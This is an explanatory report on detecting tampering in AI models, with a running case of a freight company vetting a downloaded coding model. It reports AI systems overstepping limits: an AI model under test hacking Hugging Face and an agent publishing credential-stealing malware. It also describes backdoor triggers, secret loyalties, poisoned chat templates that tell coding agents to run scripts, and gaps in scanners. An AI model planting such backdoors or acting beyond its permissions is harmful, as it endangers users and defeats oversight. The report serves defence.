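# Checking AI models for tampering: what stops defenders and what could help

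## What tampering with a model means and what a check has to show

Tampering with an AI model means changing it, secretly or without permission, in a way that affects what it does. This report mostly covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training that determine what the model does. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data. A closed model stays on its provider's machines, and outsiders can use it only through the provider's service.

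People who download, buy or audit a model have reason to ask whether someone has tampered with it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) treat this as a question of integrity, one of the three goals of information security, along with confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (systems keep running). They argue that integrity has had the least attention of the three in AI.

### How a model is made, and where someone can alter it

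A language model starts as a network with random weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds it a vast amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and a program adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The program looks for weights θ that make the average of −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) small, where p_θ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. Because this is an average, a rule that applies only to one rare phrase hardly changes its value over ordinary text, so a model can have such a rule and still do as well on ordinary tests as a clean one.

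A freshly pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as example conversations or graded answers. The developer then releases the model, either as a paid service or as files on a hub, a public site for sharing models. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. Once a model is on a hub, other people may fine-tune it again, convert it to other file formats, or publish an adapter, a small separate set of weights (often of a type called LoRA) that changes the model's behaviour when a user adds it. Finally, somebody hosts the model by running it on a machine, with software that turns each user's message into the exact text the model reads.

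Training data is the easiest part for an outsider to reach. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data from which a model learns. Developers gather pretraining text from public sources, so a poisoner needs no access to the company, and a surprisingly small number of documents can be enough. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that the poisoner cannot control whether the text gets through filtering or has the intended effect. Fine-tuning data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can be much more precise. An insider may also be able to interfere with the training process itself, for instance by changing the code that grades the model's answers.

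Once training ends, a model's weights are a file that anyone with access can edit or replace. Banerjee and Aarne worry about replacement but give direct edits low priority, because crude edits leave obvious marks and a developer can compare the weights with snapshots saved during training. That is a fair judgement for a developer guarding its own model, but it applies less to someone who downloads one, since they have no snapshots and edits need not be crude. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of the network, could plant hidden behaviour in a capable agent model. The technique requires no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

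Besides weights, a download also contains configuration files, a chat template, and sometimes Python code that loads the model. The chat template is a small program that puts every user message in the format the model expects. Someone who modifies these files can alter the model's output or attack the user's computer without changing the weights.

### Backdoors, secret loyalties and sabotage

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular condition, called the trigger, occurs. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a situation. For example, a recipe assistant might work normally except that it ends its answer with a sentence about pelicans whenever the request contains the word "marmalade". A tester who never types "marmalade" will not see this behaviour. Backdoors can have more serious consequences in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software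 tools. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists planning, tool use, command execution, changes to stored memory and data theft among the things a backdoor may affect.

A secret loyalty is planted behaviour that secretly advances the interests of a person or organisation. The recipe assistant would have one if it steered cooks towards a certain brand of flour while presenting its advice as neutral. A simple version might depend on a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about a version without one, in which a model serves the person or organisation across many situations and adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. They wrote that models did not yet have the situational awareness and agency for this but might soon.

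General sabotage makes a model worse overall, as if somebody had altered the recipe assistant so that it often converts ounces to grams incorrectly. It is the easiest of these to notice because ordinary performance tests detect it. Systematic political bias is also fairly easy to find, since an evaluator can keep asking about political subjects until a pattern emerges, although people will disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

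How much a checker can do depends on their access to the model. A checker with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them read the model's weights and internal activity. Users of a closed model normally have black-box access, while anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model has white-box access.

Researchers often use two measures, the attack success rate and the false positive rate. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If 200 test requests contain "marmalade" and 190 of the answers mention pelicans, the rate is 95 percent. Computing it requires knowing the trigger, so it measures how reliably a backdoor works but not how hard the backdoor is to find for someone who doesn't know the trigger. The false positive rate is the share of clean models,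 or harmless inputs, that a detector flags. A detector that flags 3 of 50 clean models has a false positive rate of 6 percent.

### Why a model is harder to check than a program

Even in the binary form that a machine executes, every instruction in a program has a fixed meaning. With enough time, an analyst can work out what the program does, including any branch that lets an intruder in. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from Semgrep, which makes tools for checking code, treats this reverse engineering as a fallback that buyers of software have and users of models lack. That slightly overstates what software buyers can do, since a complete analysis of a large program is rarely practical, but the contrast holds. A language model follows rules that formed during training, without anyone writing them. These rules are spread over billions of numbers, and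 analysts cannot yet get a full account of the model's behaviour by reading them.

Inspection can still be useful. In Microsoft's research, advanced AI agents could identify the anomalous edits to the weights. But recognising one sort of edit does not rule out every other sort of planted behaviour.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an older and more general difficulty. In this lecture, given on receiving the Turing Award, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of UNIX, explained how he had altered a compiler, the program that translates source code into binary. When the altered compiler translated the UNIX login program, it added an extra password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into any new compiler it produced. After one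 round of translation, he could delete both changes from the source. The source code of the login program and the compiler was then clean, but the password still worked. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

The things used to build a language model include its training data, its training code, the base model if it was fine-tuned, and often other models that wrote or graded the examples. A reviewer could read every line of a published fine-tuning dataset and find nothing wrong, yet the finished model could still have inherited a backdoor from the base model. Semgrep draws this lesson about lineage from Thompson's lecture. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) extends it to coding agents that modify themselves. After the agents improved themselves against contaminated tests, the best-scoring one reproduced a planted flaw in 12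 of 30 new tasks.

Software engineers eventually found a countermeasure, which a note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture traces to a doctoral dissertation. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary. A mismatch exposes the alteration. The method works because compiling takes little computation, the process is repeatable, and the source is available. These conditions don't hold for large language models. A training run can cost millions of dollars and seldom repeats bit for bit, and the publisher has usually withheld the training data, which is the closest thing a model has to source code.

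### Three questions that people confuse

"Is this model safe to use?" tends to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question a check has to answer is whether the file is the one the publisher released. A checker can settle this by comparing the file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with one the publisher has signed. A match doesn't show whether someone tampered with the model before it was signed, and the file will also match if the attacker is the publisher.

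Another question is whether anyone altered the model without authority. To answer it, the checker needs provenance, the documented record of where a model and its data came from and who changed them. This is separate from whether the file matches the original. A volunteer who converts a model to a more compact format produces a file that no longer matches, but means no harm, and the licence often permits the conversion. If a developer trains a model on poisoned web pages, the file it releases is authentic but contains an unauthorised change. It can also be unclear whether a change was authorised. Banerjee and Aarne discuss executives who might plant a loyalty in their own company's model, so their definition of integrity covers secret modifications as well as unauthorised ones.

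Whether the model behaves acceptably is a separate question, which users have to judge by testing it against their own needs. An untouched model may write insecure code because it learned from insecure code. A publisher may also have openly trained in a political slant or a habit of refusing that a particular buyer cannot accept. Semgrep remarks that one country's model poisoning is another country's alignment problem, alignment being the training that makes a model behave as its developer wants. That remark fits behaviour but applies less well to authority, because whether someone made a hidden change is a matter of fact, whatever anyone thinks of its content.

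### What is known of real cases

In July 2026 Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning of widely used open models. In early December 2026 that is still roughly right, but there is one exception, which means the statement was already too strong if taken literally. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 took it in during training, and that users could then get round the model's safeguards. This let users loosen the model's restrictions, but there is no public example of a popular open model secretly working against its users.

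Most of the attacks that came to light in the autumn of 2026 either left the model's weights unchanged or involved no weights at all. At the end of October, Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reported that the firm Pluto Security had found many counterfeits of the Qwen2 model on Hugging Face, and that one of the most popular contained no neural network. On 24 November, the security company JFrog described a supposedly fine-tuned Llama model whose files were a program for stealing credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent had published it, that Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and that JFrog found no real victim.

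Two days later, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported the broadest search, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models from two actors, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the larger campaign, the attacker appended a Windows remote-control program to the model files and later rewrote the chat templates so that the models would ask users to run the command that unpacks it. In the smaller one, a trigger phrase in the user's message caused the template to insert a false instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script. That template is in practice a working backdoor, located entirely outside the model's weights.

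Hugging Face was broken into in July 2026, in an attack that began with a malicious dataset. The intruder was an AI model that OpenAI was testing, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI model "very weird and unprecedented"* (2026). An intruder able to write to a hub could in principle replace popular models with altered ones. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly notes that such findings are limited, because an intruder may have had the access to ship an unauthorised package even if none shipped.

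The less likely a tampered model is to be discovered, the less reassuring it is that nobody has found evidence of tampering. Let p be the share of models that carry a backdoor and d the chance that existing checks would expose one. Leaving false positives aside, the probability that a model is backdoored, given that nobody has found anything, is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If p were 2 percent, an invented figure, and d were 10 percent, finding nothing would lower the probability only from 2 percent to about 1.8 percent. If d were 90 percent, it would fall to about 0.2 percent. Nobody has shown that d is high for backdoors in weights, and Semgrep says there is no reliable way to find them. The tool accompanying Düzgün's large scan looks for suspicious templates and surplus bytes and copies the weights unchanged, so we can infer very little about how many models have altered weights from its total of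 five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories. Publicly known cases are probably skewed towards crude attacks, because security firms already know how to look for malicious code inside a file.

### A running case

Larkfield is an invented freight company with forty programmers and no machine-learning staff. It wants a coding assistant that runs on its own servers, so that its code never leaves the building. One of its engineers has found a promising model on a public hub. The model has 70 billion parameters, or weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A small group that nobody at Larkfield has heard of made it by fine-tuning a well-known open-weight model.

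Tampering is more dangerous when the model is a coding assistant. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft post of November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Trent (2026) observes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that such an agent inherits the developer's privileges and can act with little or no human review. A backdoor that would make a chatbot write a strange paragraph could therefore expose Larkfield's passwords or its customers' data.

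Larkfield will nominally have white-box access, because it can download everything the group uploaded: the weights, the configuration files, the chat template and a one-page description. It can also download the original model from its developer for comparison, if it is willing to trust that developer. The group has not released the fine-tuning data and describes it only as "high-quality code".

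## Assigning the work: skills, responsibility and computing cost

Before Larkfield's engineer downloads the model and starts testing it, the company should decide who is responsible for the check, which harms to look for, how much time and hardware to use, and who may reject the model. Otherwise, the engineer will probably try whatever prompts come to mind, find nothing and install the model.

### Decisions before the first test

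The owner is the person responsible for the result. At Larkfield, the engineer who found the model knows it best but also wants to use it. Someone from IT security will know more about attackers and passwords but may never have trained a language model. The owner can share the work but needs working hours set aside for it and the authority to ask others for help.

The owner needs a written list of threats, because a tester can't search for "anything bad". Larkfield's list might include an assistant that writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain payment library, one that sends passwords to an outside address, and one that keeps recommending a particular cloud provider. These threats call for different work. To find the insecure code, Larkfield would run a code scanner over thousands of answers. To detect password theft, it would run the model on an isolated machine and watch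 the network traffic. The list should also record what Larkfield chooses to ignore, such as political bias, which matters little in freight software.

No test can prove that a model has no backdoor, so testing has no natural stopping point. The company should therefore set a limit in advance, such as two weeks of one engineer's time and one rented server. It should also agree on what result would make it reject the model. Someone whose project doesn't depend on the model should make that decision, because people waiting to use it will be tempted to dismiss a warning.

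### Why companies seldom tested their models

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what happens when companies do not settle these matters. The researchers interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. The field covers data poisoning and backdoors, as well as attacks that fool an untouched model with altered inputs or extract private data from it. Nearly half of the participants did not know of the field, and only one had put a defence in place.

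Mink and colleagues sort the obstacles into three groups. One is a lack of motivation and learning material. Employers, clients and courses rarely required people to know about these attacks. Those who were curious found research papers they struggled to read, or podcasts that described attacks but not remedies. Some people thought security had nothing to do with their work.

Participants also had trouble assessing the risk. Only one had tested a model for such attacks before releasing it, and none monitored a running model for them. Most measured accuracy, which a backdoor hardly changes, and some tried unusual inputs by hand. One participant offered colleagues a treat if they could break the model, which is a good way to find ordinary mistakes but unlikely to reveal a secret trigger. Another believed that attackers would have to break into the company's servers to feed its model misleading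 inputs, although outsiders could query the model directly.

The remaining obstacles came from the structure and goals of companies. The people who collected data often didn't know what the people who trained models did with it, and neither group had much contact with security staff. This is a particular problem with poisoning, because the harmful examples enter during data collection and their effect appears only once the model is in use. One participant, when asked who was responsible for security, answered, "There's no person as such". Others assigned it to web developers, IT staff or the owner of the company. Deadlines and budgets were also obstacles, and some participants would not accept a defence that made the model less accurate. A participant in defence work, the only one with specialist colleagues, thought adequate protection would take three or four experts and millions of dollars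 a year.

These interviews show which obstacles exist but not how common they are. Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. They sought people with varied backgrounds, not a representative sample, and their participants were mostly young men. Most participants built forecasting or classification models from their employers' or clients' data, so the interviews have little to do with downloading a large model from strangers.

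A larger survey from the same year, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), helps with the threat list by comparing how companies use AI with what researchers assume when they study attacks. It covered 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. For backdoors, it used an existing review of 32 papers, in 20 of which the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the training data. But at most about 11 percent of the practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might reach it, and 30 percent used no public data. Only 4.7 percent gave third parties access to both the training data and the model's inputs, which the usual backdoor attack requires.

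Backdoors are a less remote danger than this suggests, because a supplier can plant one in a model more easily, without touching the customer's data. For Larkfield, the supplier is the main concern. Almost half of the practitioners (48.1 percent) fine-tuned models that somebody else had trained, but only 12 of the 32 papers studied this situation. A company that based its threat list on the research of the time would therefore have worried too much about outsiders altering its data and too little about its suppliers.

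Grosse and colleagues also found no sign that practitioners who knew more about AI security worked on less exposed systems. That fits what Mink and colleagues heard about company structure, since an employee who understands the risk may have no say over it. The survey is limited because it relied on what people reported about their own systems, most respondents worked for companies in Europe or North America, and the review of backdoor papers concentrated on image recognition.

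### What has changed since 2023

The share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37 percent to 64 percent in a year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). Forty percent do so periodically and 24 percent once, while about a third have no process. The respondents were 804 executives, academics and other leaders in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences*. Such an assessment does not necessarily include a search for tampering. The respondents' most common worry about generative AI was leaked data, which a company can address without examining the model.

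Security practices for AI are less common among ordinary businesses. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, covered 2,112 businesses, more than half of them with fewer than ten employees. Of those using, adopting or considering AI, 24 percent had security practices for it. Much of the gap between this figure and the World Economic Forum's probably comes from who answered, because large organisations do more security work. For example, 48 percent of large UK businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, against 15 percent of all businesses.

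Interviewers for the UK survey asked for the person most responsible for cyber security, and in small businesses they most often reached a general office manager. In medium-sized businesses, only about a quarter of these people were IT directors, managers or technicians, although 70 percent of such businesses paid an outside security provider. A provider that manages firewalls and passwords may have no experience with AI models, so a company that relies on one should ask whether the contract covers them.

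Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about checking models. For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, they surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their own software, in April and May 2026. When users were asked for their three main worries about reusing models, 42.1 percent chose performance that falls short of the publisher's claims, and 18.9 percent chose security flaws in the weights or code. The table shows how both groups verified the base model that another model derives from.

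| Way of verifying a base model | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and descriptions on the hub | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| Reputation of the organisation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

The figure in the last row is higher than Mink and colleagues' interviews might suggest, but the two studies asked different people different questions. "Manual audit" could also mean just reading a configuration file. Only about 5 percent of the users Ajibode and colleagues invited took part, and they may care more about such matters than most users do.

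Some people leave the work to the hub. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 73.6 percent felt more comfortable loading one from a hub with built-in security scanners. But when the researchers uploaded test files that exploited flaws in model-loading software, Hugging Face marked two of them "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their file format. A hub's scanner can be useful, but somebody at the company still has to know what it covers.

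Weak evidence suggests that the owner should come from security and not from machine learning. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. With so few people and several statistical tests, this could easily be chance. Concern is also different from skill, and searching the weights requires someone who can load and run the model.

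Companies that lack these skills can increasingly buy them. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) counted 66 providers of AI security in 2025 and 111 in 2026. The most common service was penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a system as an intruder would. This need not include a search for backdoors in the weights, and DSIT found that AI security services were less standardised than those for ordinary software. Buyers have not demanded much more. In the UK government's older *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, 39 percent of respondents had no specific security features they expected AI companies to build into their models, and another 33 percent were unsure.

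### Memory and computing time

Even a skilled owner needs a machine that can run the model. The weights of Larkfield's model take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. Many data-centre graphics chips have 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone fill most of the memory on two chips.

The model also needs memory to store numbers for each token of the text it is working on, in every layer of the network. A typical model of this size has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, at two bytes per number. That is about a third of a megabyte per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. Two chips would have 20 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 15 such conversations at a time. Some methods of removing a backdoor involve fine-tuning the whole model, which takes far more memory. With Adam, a common training method, fine-tuning needs around 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 TB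 for Larkfield's model.

Larkfield could compress the weights to 4 bits each, which would reduce them to 35 GB and let it run the tests on one chip. The compressed model may behave slightly differently, so testing it makes most sense if the company also plans to use that version.

The largest open-weight models are much bigger. Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters and needs about 2 TB of memory at 16 bits per weight. Many models of this size use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which saves computation, but all of them still have to be in memory.

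Researchers have mostly tested backdoor detectors on smaller models. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, has mostly used models of up to 7 billion parameters. Microsoft tested its scanner on models of up to 14 billion, and ToxScreen's developers tested it on models of up to 70 billion.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | 80 GB chips for the weights alone | Tests of detectors |
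|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 | Upper end of most TrojAI models |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 1 | Largest model for Microsoft's scanner |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | Largest model for ToxScreen |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | None of these three |

Larkfield's model is five times as large as the largest model Microsoft tested its scanner on, and Large 4 is about 14 times as large as ToxScreen's largest model. A detector may work just as well on bigger models, but a buyer shouldn't assume so without test results at that size.

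Computing time depends mainly on how widely the tester searches. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so Larkfield's model needs about 140 billion operations per token. Suppose its engineer tries every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 as a possible trigger, with ten prompts for each and a combined 100 tokens per prompt and answer. The search would process 128 million tokens. On a chip that performs 200 trillion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, it would take about 25 hours and cost about $75. The actual time and cost would be higher because chips are less efficient when they generate text one token at a time.

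Trying every pair of tokens would take 128,000 times as long, or about 3.2 million chip-hours, and cost $9.6 million. The engineer would still have to recognise the planted behaviour when it appeared, and would miss any trigger that is a longer phrase or a situation. Detectors are therefore designed to work out the trigger from the model instead of guessing.

Other checks add little computing cost, even for a large model. A program can compare Larkfield's model with the original it was derived from by reading both files piece by piece, without a graphics chip. At 1 GB per second, reading all 280 GB takes less than five minutes. Working out what the differences mean takes much longer. Larkfield has to buy or rent enough hardware to run the model anyway, so it can do its prompt tests on the same machines before the programmers start using them.

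### Making the work manageable

Mink and colleagues recommend that companies explicitly assign responsibility for these risks, because staff tend to prioritize assigned tasks. They also suggest "champions", members of a machine-learning team who promote security among their colleagues. Larkfield has no such team, but a programmer interested in security could do the daily work under a named owner. A champion without allotted time or authority would face the same deadlines as the interviewees.

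Larkfield can start its threat list from existing documents. DSIT's AI Security Code of Practice sets out 13 principles, covering a system from design to retirement, and the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 builds on it. Both are general, so Larkfield would still have to add the harms that its own assistant could cause.

People are more likely to use tools that fit into the release pipeline, the series of automatic steps by which a company tests and installs software. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of any tool for defending models, although several existed, and many said they would use one if it came with the libraries and platforms they already had. Every time someone installs a new version, Larkfield's pipeline could compare the model's fingerprint with the approved one, run a fixed set of test prompts and scan the resulting code. If a step failed, the pipeline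 would block the installation until the owner had looked at it.

The effort should also depend on what the company lets the model do. If the assistant only suggests code, the programmer who reads it and the scanner that checks the finished program can still catch an insecure suggestion, so a few days of testing may be reasonable. If it can run commands with a programmer's passwords, a single harmful command may be enough to cause damage, and Larkfield should either test for much longer or withhold those permissions. The owner should record which permissions the check assumed, because a model that passed a check for suggesting code needs another before anyone lets it run commands.

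## Establishing which model one has: files, signatures and hosted services

With an owner, a threat list and a budget in place, Larkfield can start on the files. Its engineer needs to know whether they are safe to open, whether they are the files the group published, and what the group built them from. Most of these checks take minutes and don't require running the model.

### File formats that can run code

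A model file has to store the weights and enough information to arrange them correctly. A safetensors file stores little else. It begins with a short index giving the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. Loading the file essentially means copying the weights into memory. GGUF, a common format for compressed models that people run on their own computers, also holds only data of predefined types, although one of its fields can contain a chat template.

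Pickle is an older file format from the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, which the loader carries out in order. These instructions can fetch a function installed on the computer and call it with values from the file. Legitimate files use this ability to rebuild the layers of a network, but a malicious file can use it to run a system command as soon as someone loads the model.

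Pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3 percent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A buyer who refuses all Pickle files therefore gives up at most about one in ten popular repositories.

Someone who needs a Pickle model can open it with a restricted loader, which runs only instructions on an approved list. But many harmless models need something outside the list. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 219 of 1,426 repositories with Pickle models use functions rejected by the restricted loader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Qin and colleagues report that a more flexible loader, also called PickleBall, failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models. Such failures give users a reason to turn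 the protection off.

### What malware scanners catch and miss

A malware scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them and labels the file, for example, as "safe" or "unsafe". Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan. Qin and colleagues compared it with two other existing scanners and with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious Pickle models.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
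|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner could not read, which makes the results look better than they are. All three older scanners failed to read the same seven of the 92 malicious files, so PickleScan's zero leaves out at least those seven. ModelScan missed 7 of the roughly 83 malicious files it read and could not read the other 9, so it failed to catch 16 of 92, or 17 percent. A buyer should treat "could not scan" as a failed check.

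The older scanners raise so many false alarms because they judge a function mostly by its name, and harmless models use some of the same functions as malicious ones. Hugging Face had labelled 21 Pickle files in the popular repositories "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in any of them. DITTO traces how a file would use each suspicious function and asks a language model whether that use is legitimate. This removes most false alarms, but the verdict then depends on the language model. When the researchers switched to GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. They also assembled the test collection themselves, so DITTO may do worse on files from elsewhere.

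Other formats that can run code get less attention. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38 percent of 13,466 files in such formats, mainly because it looked only for Pickle. These files were not necessarily malicious. A gap in scanning remained in 2025, when Hugging Face marked the two test files described earlier as "Safe".

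Even a perfect scanner could show only that opening the file doesn't run hostile code. The recipe assistant learned its rule about pelicans in training, so the rule exists only in the weights. If the publisher stores the assistant as a safetensors file, which contains no instructions to scan, the scanner will correctly report the file as clean even though the backdoor is still there.

### Changes to the computation graph

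To run a model, software needs its computation graph as well as its weights. The graph specifies which operations to perform on the weights and in what order, and attackers can tamper with it too. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add a branch to the graph. The branch does nothing until a trigger appears, and then it overrides the normal result.

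Retraining leaves the branch in place because the branch doesn't depend on learned weights. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers reset all the weights of an image classifier and retrained it on clean data. The backdoor in the graph still worked 96.2 percent of the time, while the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in the weights fell below 2 percent. Reading the graph doesn't reliably reveal such a backdoor, since only 37 percent of professional reviewers in a user study noticed an added branch.

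It is unclear how often architectural backdoors occur outside laboratories. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised 352,000 warnings of all kinds about 51,700 models. Some were for suspected architectural backdoors, but Childress and colleagues point out that nobody has publicly shown that any of the flagged branches can be triggered.

A buyer can avoid much of the problem by not taking the graph from the publisher. ONNX files contain the graph along with the weights. A safetensors file has no graph, so the loading software builds one, either from a standard implementation of the architecture or from Python code in the repository. Larkfield's model derives from a well-known one, so it should load with the repository's code disabled, using the standard implementation in the company's own copy of the library. If it doesn't, the engineer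 should find out why before going further. Someone could still have tampered with the library or with a program that converts models between formats, which is the problem Thompson described for compilers.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short code, the digital fingerprint mentioned earlier. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The code for a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a model with 70 billion alters the code just as thoroughly. Finding a different file that produces a given code would take around 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits, so two files with the same code can be treated as identical.

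How useful a match is depends on where the expected hash came from. Suppose an attacker uploads the recipe assistant with the pelican backdoor and prints its hash on the same page. A cook downloads the file, computes the hash and gets a match. The match shows that the cook has an intact copy of the attacker's file. Tanveer (2026) likewise points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious file does not show that the file is harmless.

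A match shows more only if the expected hash reaches the user by a route the attacker doesn't control. It could come from the developer's own website or from a record the buyer made earlier. The second option suits Larkfield well. A publisher can replace files on a hub without changing the model's name, so the approved fingerprints in the company's pipeline should be the hashes of the files the engineer tested.

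### Signatures and who uses them

A digital signature lets users confirm that a hash came from a particular publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the hash to produce the signature. Verification software then uses the public key to check the signature against the files. A successful check proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files.

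A model usually consists of several files, and an attacker might replace only one of them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign them together. The signing software lists every file with its hash and signs the list. The listed files can include the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If someone alters any listed file, verification fails.

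Publishers can lose their signing keys or have them stolen. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account and, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, gets a short-lived certificate for the signature. According to *Sentry* (2025), a public log then records the signer's identity and the signature, so outsiders can see what someone has signed in a publisher's name.

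Anyone verifying a signature has to know whose signature to expect. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users of its older Granite models to check for a particular email address and login service. Without that step, a valid signature would show only that somebody had signed the files. Larkfield knows nothing about the group that made its model, so a signature could show that version 2 came from the same people as version 1, but not whether those people are honest.

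A signature's guarantee also holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, as Google (2025) states. The company recommends verifying the signature whenever someone uploads a model to a hub, selects it for use, or trains it further.

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In *Securing AI supply chains* (2025), Cohere announced signatures for all its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs its Granite language models but still calls the feature experimental.

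The available counts of signing for Hugging Face as a whole are old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21 percent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that people signed about 0.1 percent of the 2.02 million changes they made to a large set of Hugging Face models in 2023. Hugging Face marked only 23.9 percent of those signatures as valid. Both counts predate the OpenSSF specification and cover a different kind of signature, so the share signed today could be quite different.

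The same study found that 97.1 percent of files added in 2023 to Maven Central, a Java software site that requires signatures, were signed. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, a major software supply-chain attack, had no discernible effect on signing at any of the four sites. Requiring signatures on the hub would therefore probably increase signing more than another warning would. But such a rule wouldn't be enough, because only 72.9 percent of Maven Central's signatures from 2023 were valid. Nearly all the failures involved public keys that were expired, missing or otherwise faulty.

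### Records of ancestry

A model's ancestry is the part of its provenance that covers which model it came from, what data its makers used and who changed it. On Hugging Face, publishers can declare some of this with tags, though a tag is only the publisher's claim. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6 percent of 1,922,385 models named a base model and 7.1 percent named training datasets. Models trained from scratch have no base model to name, so somewhat fewer models are missing this information than the first figure suggests.

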